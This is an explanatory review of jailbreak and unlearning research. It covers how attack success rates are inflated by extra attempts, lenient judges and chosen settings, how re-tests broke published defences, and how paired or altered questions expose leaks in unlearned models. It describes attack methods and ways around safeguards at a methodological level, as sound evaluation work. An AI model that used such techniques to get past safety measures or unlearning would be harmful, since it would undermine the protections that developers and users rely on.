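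Later benchmarks added more scores. *MUSE* (2024) checks six things: whether the model still repeats text it was meant to forget word for word, whether it still knows the content, whether an outsider can tell that the text was in the training data, whether other abilities survive, and whether the method copes with larger removals and with repeated ones. OpenUnlearning, a framework that combines many methods and metrics, appeared in the Datasets and Benchmarks track of NeurIPS 2025, according to the reference list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That track lets researchers earn credit for building benchmarks as well as for scoring well on them, a point often missing from the older complaint about incentives.

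### Did the benchmarks cause the growth?

The best yearly figures for jailbreaks cover security research on language models more broadly. For *LLLMs*, Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 250,000 papers from January 2022 to March 2025. They narrowed these to 14,648 papers on the limitations of language models by filtering for keywords and having a language model rate the abstracts. Their "security risks" topic includes jailbreaks, backdoors and other attacks. Most of the papers come from arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for review.

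| Year | arXiv papers collected | Papers with language model keywords |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 52,642 | 5,726 |
| 2023 | 66,179 | 13,361 |
| 2024 | 85,645 | 27,700 |
| 2025, first quarter | 22,791 | 8,688 |

In 2023 the share of language model papers on arXiv that dealt with security rose by 163%, or about 2.6-fold, while the number of papers with language model keywords rose 2.3-fold. Multiplying the two suggests that the number of security papers grew about sixfold. This estimate is rough because Kostikova and colleagues calculated the share from a stricter count of language model papers than the one in the table.

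Most of the growth in security papers seems to reflect the growth of research on language models in general, rather than the release of AdvBench in the middle of that year. The share of papers on hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, rose by 223% in the same year, and AdvBench had nothing to do with that. Among papers on limitations, security's share rose only from around 9% to 11% over the whole period.

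The dates don't settle whether AdvBench caused the growth either. Kostikova and colleagues place the turning point for limitations research in the second quarter of 2023, before AdvBench, and link it to ChatGPT and the large models that followed. In arXiv's machine learning category, however, security papers rose sharply in late 2023, which is when an effect of AdvBench would show up. But Meta released Llama 2 in the same month as AdvBench, so within a few days researchers got both a shared list of requests and a free chat model trained to refuse them. Either could explain the rise.

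The growth of jailbreak research probably also led to shared benchmarks. HarmBench, a standard test, could compare 18 attacks in February 2024 because researchers had already published so many.

Bogen and colleagues searched arXiv on 4 December 2024 for papers mentioning unlearning or model forgetting and found 810. Three were from 2017 and 428 were from 2024, more than from all earlier years together. The 2024 count is not clear evidence that TOFU and WMDP set off a surge, because a field that doubles every year always produces about as many papers in its latest year as in all earlier years combined. Starting from three papers in 2017, annual doubling gives 381 papers by the end of 2023 and another 384 in 2024. The actual figures were 362 papers from 2016 to 2023 and, at the pace of the first eleven months, about 460 for 2024.

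By this estimate, the 2024 total was about a fifth above a trend that began years before the benchmarks, and other developments that year could explain part of the excess. The estimate assumes smooth doubling, but a slow start followed by a jump in 2023 would fit the same totals. That jump would also have come before TOFU.

A second count supports this. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) searched four databases on 7 July 2024 and found 972 papers. After it removed duplicates, short papers, and papers that were too old or off topic, 261 remained, and it reviewed 103 of them from leading venues. Leading conferences take months to review a paper, so researchers must have written most of those 103 before or around the time TOFU came out.

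Privacy law explains part of the earlier growth. At least 106 of the papers that Bogen and colleagues found, all from 2020 or later, mention the GDPR or the right to be forgotten in their abstracts. They searched only abstracts, so the true number is higher. The effect of press attention is harder to separate from that of the benchmarks, because the news articles on machine forgetting that Bogen and colleagues cite, from Axios, Politico and TechCrunch, all appeared between January and July 2024, the same months as TOFU, WMDP and *MUSE*. None of these counts includes who funded the research.

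The benchmarks had a clearer effect on how people tested their methods. Thaker and colleagues looked at 72 papers from 2024 in a public list of research on unlearning for language models. They found that 82% used a forget set and a retain set, almost half used one of the five most popular benchmarks, and 31% used TOFU or WMDP. Papers that used the top five received about 80% of all the citations, perhaps because using a popular benchmark attracts citations or because the list includes the much-cited papers that introduced the benchmarks. Either way, a newcomer looking for a paper to imitate would probably find one that used a top-five benchmark.

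WMDP's developers warned that testing on WMDP alone could give a false sense of safety. Thaker and colleagues cite four papers that tested only on WMDP.

### What a typical comparison costs

Nguyen and colleagues' study is a fair example of a jailbreak comparison. They test eight methods on three open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, with 50 requests for each combination, which makes 1,200 cases. They report the settings for each method but not the computing time, so the figures below are estimates based on assumed speeds and prices.

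Across all eight methods, each model has to write at most 47 answers per request, or 7,050 answers for 50 requests and three models. If each answer is 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) long and a graphics processor (GPU) writes 50 tokens a second, this takes about 20 hours. Two of the methods also search through large numbers of candidate inputs, up to 128,000 per request for GCG and 25,600 for the other, or 23 million in total. If each candidate is 100 tokens long and the GPU reads 10,000 tokens a second, the search takes 64 hours.

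The comparison takes about 84 GPU-hours, or perhaps 100 with the judging. At $3 an hour for a rented GPU, it costs about $300. A laboratory with eight GPUs of its own could finish it overnight. Even if the estimate were too low by a factor of ten, the comparison would cost only $3,000.

Meta reported using about 1.46 million GPU hours to train the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, around 14,600 times as much as the jailbreak comparison. At the same price, that would cost about $4.4 million, and the laboratory with eight GPUs would need 21 years. Testing whether a model that never saw dangerous material is safer than one that has unlearned it can require a training run of that kind. Most universities therefore can't produce the obvious comparison model for WMDP, whereas TOFU's takes one GPU very little time. Researchers can study smaller models instead, but then they have to argue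 that the result carries over.

Buying 7,050 answers from a company with a closed model might cost less than renting the GPUs, but methods that need the model's parameters won't run, and the company can change or withdraw the model before anyone repeats the experiment. Hong and colleagues ran into the first problem when they evaluated 11 models with 20 attacks, nine defences and 100 harmful requests. Every possible combination, including runs without an attack or a defence, would come to 231,000 answers. They released 166,200, probably largely because some attacks need more access than some models allow.

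That evaluation is still about 140 times as large as the 1,200-case comparison. The small experiments that dominate jailbreak research depend on a few groups that do much more work to build the shared tools.

Limited computing resources can also make a comparison less reliable. In the estimate above, the two search methods take three quarters of the computing time, and one of them is GCG, the baseline that reviewers are most likely to know. An author short of time or money can save the most by running GCG for fewer steps, which also tends to make a new method look better. Nguyen and colleagues say they adapted the attacks to their computing resources. They weren't promoting a method of their own, so they had no reason to favour any of the eight, but most authors who choose settings for their baselines do have such a reason.

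### Rando's case against the next jailbreak paper

A well-known complaint about this literature is *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a blog post by the security researcher Javier Rando that ICLR accepted for its 2025 conference. Rando compares jailbreak research to ImageNet, the image recognition benchmark on which research groups competed for years to get the lowest error rate. He thinks academics now compete for slightly higher attack success rates and learn little about why safeguards fail.

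Rando objects to the work that followed the early jailbreak papers, not to the early papers themselves. The first ones showed that refusal training breaks down when the input changes, and the first automated methods showed that people could exploit this on a large scale. He asks researchers to decide whether they are looking for a new vulnerability or a better attack on a known one, and he considers the second academically uninteresting. His typical example is a paper that takes models already known to be vulnerable to a method, changes the method slightly and reports a gain of 5%. On a set of 50 requests, a gain of five percentage points is two or three requests.

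His tests for a jailbreak paper at a main conference are these:

- It should break a model or defence that somebody claims is robust, using requests that the system's own policy says it should refuse.
- It should not be another variation on a known weakness. If a developer has patched one attack, showing that a small change gets around the patch adds little, because everyone knows that patches leave the underlying weakness in place.
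- Otherwise, it should explore new threats, such as those that come with models that handle images and sound or that act as agents.

He says people should not work on new jailbreaks without a very good reason. He also wants defences to meet a high standard, and refers researchers to the lessons computer vision learned from defences that failed.

He points out that the field still measures robustness with the original GCG from 2023 and ignores its slightly improved successors. If the improvements mattered, people who test defences would want the stronger attacks. Nguyen and colleagues' 2026 study fits his description. Its eight methods include GCG, and six of them date from 2023 and two from 2024. This is mild support, because the researchers chose the methods for variety and familiar baselines also make results easier to compare. But it does suggest that two years of later attacks produced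 little that they needed.

Rando also cites the history of buffer overflows, a type of memory error that lets an attacker take control of a program. He says that after a famous early article explained them, the influential work introduced new ways to exploit the error and protections that are now standard. Security researchers, by his account, did not write hundreds of papers on yet another overflow attack. He gives no counts, and the comparison may make security research look better than it is, because the security conferences in Zhang's sample leaned further towards attacks than NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR did.

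He doesn't count how many jailbreak papers fail his tests, either. Somebody could apply the tests to the attack papers among the 272 studies in Hong and colleagues' collection, although people might well disagree about what counts as a new vulnerability. Until then, his claim that most of the papers look the same is the judgment of an expert who has read many of them.

Researchers can sometimes follow Rando's advice for a few hundred dollars, much like the comparison above, by testing a defence that comes with an open-weight model. The larger obstacle is risk. A small variation on a known attack will almost certainly produce a number to report, while an attempt to break a robust defence may leave a student with nothing to submit by the deadline. Rando's post addresses individual researchers, but that risk is probably a large part of why so many of them choose the variation.

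### The replies

One of three replies Rando records from colleagues is that researchers are bad at judging the impact of their own work, so reviewers should share the responsibility. Rando agrees that people tend to think their own paper is the one worth writing, and recommends asking outsiders for their views at the planning stage. The claim about researchers is plausible, but the reply expects a lot from reviewers. The paired NeurIPS committees often disagreed, and in Huang's analysis ICLR scores had little to do with a paper's later effect on research. Reviewers can turn down an obvious copy, but they seem no better than authors at predicting which attack will matter. Asking colleagues early also gets their views before anyone has spent months on the project.

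Another reply is that incremental work is still valuable because it brings people into the field and builds knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely accepts this but thinks the same people could often do more good on less crowded problems. The growth in papers shows that many people entered the field, but not whether they stayed or moved on to harder questions. Tracking what people who published their first jailbreak paper in 2023 were working on by 2026 would test the reply fairly directly.

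Silva and Oduro's data give Rando's side some support, since papers on red-teaming far outnumber those on topics such as deception and dangerous capabilities. But some of those neglected topics need access or computing power that newcomers lack, so newcomers must often choose between writing a jailbreak paper and working outside safety. For them, the community-building reply seems right.

The last reply is that the field may be making progress, because systems are getting harder to break in practice. Rando agrees that they are, but attributes most of the improvement to other protections that companies put around their models and outsiders can't inspect. He says that every system can still be broken in the worst case, and that the secrecy makes it harder to tell what the field has learned.

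The results for the three small models in Nguyen and colleagues' study are consistent with his view. Averaged over the eight attacks, Qwen3-8B, from 2025, was jailbroken more often than Llama 2-7B, from 2023, according to all three judges. Different companies made the two models and one comparison can't establish a trend, but it gives no sign that small open-weight models became more robust over those two years. If the progress is mostly in closed systems, academic jailbreak papers may still have contributed by showing companies what to block, though only the companies know how much they relied on them.

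## Whether reported gains in attack success hold up

Most jailbreak papers justify a new method by reporting a higher attack success rate than an earlier method's. The rate can rise because the attack is stronger, but also because the researchers allowed more attempts, used a more lenient judge or picked a favourable setting.

### What goes into the rate

Nguyen and colleagues write out the usual definition with the judge and the number of attempts as parts of it. A benchmark has n harmful requests, an attack may collect up to K answers to each, and a judge, J, marks every answer as a success or a failure. Then

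ASR(J, K) = (number of requests with at least one answer that J marks as a success) ÷ n

The attack success rate is the share of requests that get at least one harmful answer. An attack that gets 99 refusals and one harmful answer to a request therefore scores the same on that request as an attack that works every time.

If each attempt at a request independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of K attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, that chance is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 and about 98% for 400, even though the attack is the same.

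Converting a one-attempt success rate into a 90-attempt rate requires knowing how the chance of success varies between requests. If every request has a 1% chance per attempt, 90 attempts succeed on about 60% of requests. If half the requests have a 2% chance and the other half can never succeed, the average chance is still 1%, but 90 attempts succeed on about 42% of requests.

The judge adds its own errors. When the attack gets one answer per request,

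reported rate = (share of real successes the judge catches) × (true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly passes) × (1 − true rate)

If an attack's true success rate is 5%, a judge that catches 90% of real successes and wrongly passes 20% of failures gives a success rate of 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 23.5%. About four in five of the successes it counts are failures. When the true rate is 50%, the same judge gives 55%, so false passes distort the result most when attacks rarely work, as they do against well-protected models. Authors who knew both error rates could use them to correct the reported rate, but with 50 requests the corrected figure would have a standard error of more than eight percentage points.

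Extra attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. In an illustration by Nguyen and colleagues, a judge mistakes 1% of failures for successes, and an attack gets 50 attempts at each request. If the errors are independent, the attack's measured success rate is about 39.5% even when none of the answers is harmful. A judge that does very well in tests on single answers can therefore be unsuitable for scoring attacks that make many attempts.

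### Rates that answer different questions

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish two ways a comparison of success rates can fail. The rates may measure different things, as a one-attempt rate and a 90-attempt rate do. Or they may measure the same thing inaccurately, for instance because the judge makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's. The paper likens the first problem to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, which would be unfair no matter how many patients were added.

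A 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG, the standard baseline, on a version of Llama 2. The new method collected 392 answers to each request and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest, while GCG got a single answer. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding per answer, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The new method may still be the better one, but comparing these two figures can't establish that.

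Huang and colleagues had attributed their results to sampling settings, which control how a model chooses its words. Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment, taking 49 answers to each request under each of 49 settings. A single answer succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all the settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries varied widely. So the settings mattered mainly because the original study counted the best of many attempts.

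Baselines often get too few attempts as well. Chu and colleagues allowed each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts per request, but their baseline sent each unchanged request only once. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the unchanged requests 50 times each to the smallest Llama 2 chat model, the success rate was 83%. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model, and most had scored below 60%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the judges differed and Chouldechova and colleagues chose a sampling setting that favours repeated attempts. Still, the result casts doubt on how much many of the methods improve on repeating the request.

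Nguyen and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared eight methods on three open-weight models, using 50 requests. On one of the models, Vicuna-7B, one method succeeded on 64% of requests when allowed up to 25 answers per request, and another succeeded on 32% when allowed only one. When both were allowed up to five, the first method's success rate fell to 16% and the second's rose to 66%.

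That experiment changed the number of answers and also cut the leading method from five separate searches to one, so Nguyen and colleagues don't attribute the whole reversal to the number of attempts. They ran no significance tests. If we treat the scores as independent samples, the original lead is more than three standard errors and the later deficit nearly six, so chance in the choice of requests is unlikely to explain either. Variation between runs could be larger than variation from the choice of requests, but they didn't repeat their runs, so it is unmeasured here.

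The researchers also sent each unchanged request to Llama 2 100 times. In the main benchmark, with one attempt per request, none of the three judges counted any of the 50 requests as a success. With 100 attempts, the strictest judge counted 50% of the requests as successes, and one of the researchers, who read answers informally, estimated about 42%.

Real attackers do try many times, so a many-attempt success rate often describes the danger better than a one-attempt rate. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, argue that a provider may notice someone who sends many very similar requests, so a method that needs only a few attempts can be more dangerous than its score suggests. Both points are reasons to report success at several numbers of attempts, but they don't make it fair to compare a success rate over 392 attempts with one from a single attempt.

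### What judges get wrong

Early jailbreak papers mostly used AdvBench's keyword rule, which counts an attack as successful if the response contains no stock refusal phrases. In 2024 Souly and colleagues published StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 forbidden requests with a scoring method meant to exclude "empty" jailbreaks, in which the model doesn't refuse but gives no useful help.

StrongREJECT's written instructions have a judge decide whether the answer is a refusal and rate how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. A refusal scores zero. Otherwise the score is (specific + convincing − 2) ÷ 8, which runs from 0 to 1. Nguyen and colleagues count anything above 0.5 as a success, so ratings of 4 and 3 pass with 0.625, while two ratings of 3 give 0.5 and fail. The method is stricter than the keyword rule but not especially harsh, because the instructions tell the judge to choose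 the higher rating when in doubt.

Nguyen and colleagues measured attack success with the keyword rule, a trained classifier and a Qwen3 model following StrongREJECT's instructions. Across the three models, one of their eight methods averaged 96.0% under the keyword rule and 62.7% under the classifier, ranking first on both, but it averaged 2.7% under the Qwen3 judge and ranked last. They read the 50 final answers Vicuna gave to this method and found that 31 restated the request in English without answering it.

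The data include no independently labelled answers, so they can't establish how accurate any of the judges is. The restated requests suggest that the Qwen3 judge was more accurate for this method, but it wasn't always the strictest. For another method, the classifier found no successes on any model, while the Qwen3 judge gave a success rate of 37.3%. Qwen3 had also helped produce the inputs for two of the eight methods, and it gave one of those two the highest success rate, 52.7%. That may be a coincidence, but it is a good reason to use a separate model as the final judge.

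A judge can also favour one model over another while being equally accurate on both. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each give harmful answers to half of the attacks, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. On system A, it catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of failed ones as successes, so it reports a 46% success rate. On system B, it catches 90% and wrongly counts 30%, so it reports 60%. A therefore looks 14 points safer, although the two are equally unsafe.

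An automated judge exaggerated the difference in safety between OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's researchers ran both models on StrongREJECT's 313 requests. Beyer and colleagues estimated from the published chart that the judge rated 274 of o1's responses and 247 of Claude's as safe, a highly significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). Human reviewers rated 92% of o1's responses and 90% of Claude's as safe, which is not a significant difference (p ≈ 0.38). Compared with the human ratings, the judge understated Claude's safety by about 11 percentage points and o1's by about 4.5. Beyer and colleagues still accept the OpenAI paper's overall conclusion because it also rests on larger internal tests.

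*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the most direct test of judges. Its researchers collected answers from four open-weight models to 100 HarmBench requests, using five methods, one of which was simply sending the request. They had people label 6,642 of the answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and counted scores of 3 or more as harmful. The labellers judged whether the model was trying to comply, even if its answer wouldn't work, which is a more lenient standard than StrongREJECT's.

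The researchers labelled only answers that StrongREJECT's trained judge had already marked as successes. People rated 1,437 of these, or about 22%, as harmful. (The paper appears to have swapped the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers for each combination of model and method. Guessing would be right half the time on this subset, and the judges did only slightly better on average. Changing one judge's threshold for success hardly helped.

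The judges' near-coin-flip accuracy in this study doesn't carry over to answers in general, because the study left out nearly all plain refusals, which are easy to recognise and make up most answers to attacks. If a judge got 900 refusals right and did little better than guess on 100 ambiguous answers, its overall accuracy would be about 95%, which may be why earlier checks of these judges looked so good. But the attack success rate depends on how the ambiguous answers are judged, so the study tested the judges where their errors matter.

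The study also shows that a judge's errors can change which attack looks best. In one comparison, the researchers multiplied each method's reported success rate by the share of its marked successes that people confirmed. The method with the highest reported rate then had the lowest rate. That method can make up to 10,000 attempts per request, so the judge has many chances to err.

This correction can lower a rate but never raise it, because nobody labelled the answers that the judge rejected. It may also lower some rates too much. If the judge marks ten answers to one request as successes, and each has an independent 22% chance of being real, there is a 92% chance that at least one is real. Answers to the same request tend to resemble each other, so the true chance is probably lower, but the researchers also recommend collecting several marked successes for a request before counting it as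 broken.

Using several judges helps less than one might expect. On some requests the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still mostly wrong. Beyer and colleagues ran ten attacks on 25 models and compared two popular judges, HarmBench's and StrongREJECT's, on about 5.27 million answers. HarmBench's judge gave higher success rates, by as much as 25 points for some attacks but far less for others. Disagreement of that size shows that a ranking may depend on the judge, while agreement doesn't show that the ranking is right. (Leo Schwinn worked on both studies, so they aren't fully independent.)

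Attack success rates can also mislead when the test requests aren't clearly forbidden. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests that Chu and colleagues had classed as political activities forbidden by OpenAI's policy. They judged that complying would clearly break the policy in one case, might break it in seven and clearly would not in two. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Even a perfect judge of compliance would have reported similar rates, since the models were complying with requests that were mostly not clearly forbidden.

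### Small samples and chosen settings

Even with a perfect judge, an attack's measured success rate is uncertain because researchers test a limited number of requests. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. They found papers that used as few as 40 or 50 requests, often without explaining how the requests were chosen, and they say that papers rarely report uncertainty.

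Authors often claim small gains in attack success, which take many requests to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement from 58% to 63%, a researcher would need about 1,500 requests for each method. Testing both methods on the same requests would reduce the number to about 800 if the methods gave different results on a quarter of them. Neither HarmBench nor JailbreakBench has even 800.

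Small choices in the software can change the measured success rate as much as a better attack would. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B in several reasonable ways, which differed in details such as numerical precision and conversation formatting. When they kept the model's standard instructions, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. A researcher could therefore report a ten-percentage-point gain over GCG without a better attack, by running GCG in one of the less effective ways.

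Beyer and colleagues also set out the case for small tests. They cost less, they let researchers with little computing power try ideas quickly, and 50 requests are enough to detect a large effect. Other parts of machine learning, such as image generation, have advanced despite flawed measures. This is a fair defence of the early jailbreak papers, but a weak one for a paper whose contribution is a gain of a few points over an existing method.

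Most attacks have several settings, and authors choose which to report. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) propose reporting results for every setting tried, along with two new measures. The Variant Sensitivity Measure is (best rate − average rate) ÷ best rate, so it is zero if all settings work equally well and close to one if only one of many settings works well. Union coverage is the share of requests that succeed under at least one setting. They tested two published attacks on 100 HarmBench requests.

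| Attack and model | Settings | Best setting | Average setting | Sensitivity | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

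The best setting of the bijection learning attack on Mistral-7B had an 81% success rate, about five times the average across settings. Reporting only the 81% would mislead readers who expected the attack to work that well in general. It would also understate the danger, because every request succeeded under at least one setting. Maple and colleagues accept the best rate as a legitimate measure of what an attacker can do, but want authors to publish the other figures beside it.

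Both new figures have problems. Union coverage counts a request as broken if any of 36 settings succeeds, so it rises with the number of attempts and gives the judge 36 chances to make a mistake. The sensitivity figure depends on which settings the authors list. Six of the 36 settings on Mistral-7B account for most of the successes, with an average success rate of 65.7%. An author who listed only those six would report the same best rate of 81% but a sensitivity of 0.19 instead of 0.80. The proposal would work better if someone other than the author chose the list of settings, perhaps a benchmark's developers.

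### Reporting rules and what they would cost

Nguyen et al. and Chouldechova et al. both want researchers to define success, report how many attempts each method had, and give unchanged requests as many attempts as the attack. Beyer et al. ask for confidence intervals, complete benchmarks instead of unexplained subsets, and a comparison at either equal effort or equal success. They also want researchers who propose a new attack to read roughly 100 answers themselves to check that the judge still works. Chouldechova et al. go further and ask for the judge's error rates for each model and each attack.

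The table shows the estimated extra cost of a comparison as large as the one by Nguyen and colleagues. The estimate assumes a GPU that costs $3 an hour and takes ten seconds an answer, as in the earlier estimate, and a person who takes two minutes to read and label each answer.

| Rule | Extra work | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| State the judge, the definition of success and the number of attempts | Writing | An hour or two |
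| Add confidence intervals | A short calculation | Under an hour |
| Give unchanged requests 25 attempts | 3,750 answers | 10 GPU-hours, about $30 |
| Report every setting tried | Keeping and tabulating existing results | A few hours |
| Check 100 answers for each method | 800 answers | 27 hours of reading |
| Check 100 answers for each method on each model | 2,400 answers | 80 hours of reading |
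| Use 1,500 requests instead of 50 | 30 times the computing | About $9,000 instead of $300 |

Most of the rules are easy to follow, and those alone would have exposed the comparison of 392 attempts with one. Reading answers takes longer and means spending days on unpleasant material. A check of 100 answers is also imprecise. If a person confirms 80 of them, the true share could be from about 72% to 88%, which is enough to catch a judge that is badly wrong but not to support a five-point gain. Only the larger test would do that, and many students can't afford the $9,000 it costs.

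Reported attack success rates can't always be corrected later. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because earlier studies had not kept records detailed enough to recalculate the rates. They also found that papers often define the success rate ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. Saving every model answer takes almost no effort and would let other researchers apply a better judge years later.

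The larger drawback for an author may be a lower score, since giving the baseline equal attempts and discarding the judge's false successes will usually shrink the reported gain. When reviewers treat that gain as a proxy for quality, authors who follow these rules are at a disadvantage unless the conference requires everyone to follow them. Reviewers could check most of the rules by reading the paper.

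NeurIPS published the argument by Chouldechova and colleagues as a position paper, but it is not established that NeurIPS or any other conference requires attack papers to follow any of these rules. Even researchers who support them don't always manage to follow them. Nguyen and colleagues ask for repeated runs, independent labels and a final judge that played no part in the attacks, but acknowledge that their own study has none of these.

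## Whether published defences and unlearning methods hold up

The faults that inflate a new attack's success rate can also make a defence look better than it is. If researchers test a defence with badly configured attacks or allow few attempts, they will report a low attack success rate. Tests of unlearning have a similar weakness, because a model can fail a benchmark's questions on a subject and still retain the information needed to answer them.

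### Passing a static test

Authors can run a static test with public code in a few days and report the result in one row of a table. They also know which attacks it includes while they design the defence. The position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that one common defence for language models is to train the model against attacks that are known to work. Testing such a model on the same attacks mostly shows that the training worked.

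Averaging over attacks hides another weakness. If nine attacks each succeed 1% of the time against a defence and a tenth succeeds 40% of the time, the average is 4.9%. That looks good in a table, but a real attacker would use the tenth attack.

A defence can also score well by making the same mistakes as the judge. Rando and colleagues give the example of a defence that filters the model's answers with a classifier similar to the judge. The judge will then miss most of the harmful answers that the filter misses, so the defence may score almost perfectly without stopping them.

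Bugs in the attack code also make a defence look stronger than it is, because some attacks fail due to the bugs and not the defence. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing language models, corrects errors in how existing tools prepare text for the model and process answers in batches. These corrections alone raised measured attack success by up to 28%.

### What an adaptive evaluation takes

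Building attacks for a particular defence is largely mechanical when the defended model is an image classifier. The tester can calculate how small changes to the picture affect the classifier's error, then repeatedly change the picture in whatever way increases the error most. The tester can also check that the test itself works. More computing power should never make an attack weaker, and an attacker who can change the picture without limit should always win, since they could replace it with a different picture. If a defence survives an unlimited attack, the test is probably faulty.

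Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that language models lack most of these conveniences. Text changes one word at a time, so the calculation that works for pixels is much less useful. Automated attacks often succeed far less than 100% of the time even on models with no added defence, and skilled people still do better. An unlimited automated attack may therefore fail against a weak model, so the check with an unlimited attacker doesn't work. A low success rate can mean that the defence is strong or that the attack is poor.

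So the result depends heavily on who does the testing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes red-teaming as dependent on skill and often not rigorous, and notes that it regularly misses failures before a model's release. The expense of testing is mostly people's time. The static comparison of eight jailbreak methods described earlier would cost about $300 in computing. If a skilled researcher earning $60 an hour needs two weeks to attack one defence, the wages come to $4,800, or 16 times as much. The two weeks are a guess, and some defences would take only an afternoon to break.

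It is also hard to know when to stop testing a defence. Testers can stop once an attack succeeds, but if they have failed for two weeks, they might still succeed in the third. They are usually the defence's own authors, who have less to publish if they break it. Reviewers can't easily tell whether a failed adaptive attack was a serious attempt, and may well accept the paper either way.

### What happened when others re-tested

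Defences for image classifiers have the longest record of re-testing. Researchers learned in the early 2010s that tiny changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it, and many defences followed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine that ICLR had accepted that year and got around six completely and one partly. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) examined 13 from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and got around all of them, although the original papers had tried to test their defences against attacks designed to defeat them. Schwinn and colleagues put the total from such re-tests at more than 50 defences from leading conferences.

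These counts don't give a failure rate for all published defences, because the re-testers chose which ones to examine and may have picked those that looked weak. But Schwinn and colleagues add that the re-testers often used standard attacks that already existed when the defence was published. In those cases, the defence's authors could have run the test themselves and reviewers could have asked for it.

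In February 2025 Schwinn and colleagues predicted that nobody would repeat this re-testing on the same scale for language models, because the models are expensive to run, the attacks are inefficient and many researchers would lack the resources and incentive. Later that year Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested 12 language model defences. Most had originally reported near-zero attack success, but the re-test found rates above 90% for most of them. The prediction could still be right about most researchers, since one large re-test needs only a few experts with plenty of resources. Defences slightly outnumber attacks among the NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR papers in Zhang's sample, and these results suggest that many of the language model defences published there would also fail if re-tested.

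### Asking unlearned models slightly different questions

The position paper *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* makes the most detailed case against unlearning benchmarks. Thaker and colleagues deliberately used very mild tests, limited to sensible English questions that an ordinary user might ask about the benchmark's own subject. They excluded nonsense strings, automated searches for weak points and any access to the model's internals. If a method fails these tests, there is little need to test it against a determined attacker.

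Each question in TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, concerns a single author. Thaker and colleagues joined two of its questions, one about an author the model should have forgotten and one about an author it should remember. A model never trained on the first author makes up an answer to that question and answers the other correctly. The unlearned models tended to treat both authors alike. One model, trained to prefer refusals, replied that it wasn't sure it could help, so it didn't answer the question about the author it should remember. Another method, ECO, uses a classifier to decide whether a question concerns forgotten material. The classifier labelled the joined question harmless, and the model answered both parts correctly, including the part about the author it should have forgotten.

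Thaker and colleagues measured the damage with ROUGE-L recall, the fraction of a reference answer's words that reappear in the same order in the model's answer. Both methods scored well on retain questions asked alone and much worse when a forget question came with them. Gradient ascent, a simple method that runs training in reverse on the forget set, scored lower on retain questions asked alone but kept that score in the paired test. A reader of the original benchmark would have ranked it below the other two and missed this advantage.

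WMDP uses multiple-choice questions, so Thaker and colleagues instead replaced one wrong option in each retain question with the name of a virus that appears often in the unlearning material. They removed questions containing "EXCEPT" or "NOT", because the new option might have been correct for those. The original model generally did slightly better after the change, probably because the new option was easy to dismiss. They mainly tested RMU, a method published with WMDP that pushes the model's internal representation of dangerous text towards random values. The RMU model's accuracy across the general-knowledge questions fell by 28%, to roughly the level of guessing. A version of RMU with extra training for robustness did worse than guessing in every category they tested.

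Thaker and colleagues accept that language models are sensitive to the wording of any question, but this doesn't explain their WMDP result, because the same change didn't hurt the original model, which had not gone through unlearning. The TOFU result is more open to interpretation. A company that cares only about preventing leaks might be happy with a model that refuses a mixed question, but it should then report the lost answers as a drawback, which the original benchmark doesn't measure.

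### What the benchmarks have in common

Both experiments exploit the clean separation between forget and retain questions. A method can score well by learning to tell the two sets apart, without removing any knowledge. Real questions often belong to both sets. In *BLUR*, a follow-up benchmark from the same group, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraine. The answer is ordinary medical knowledge, but Botox is also a toxin that a model might have had to unlearn.

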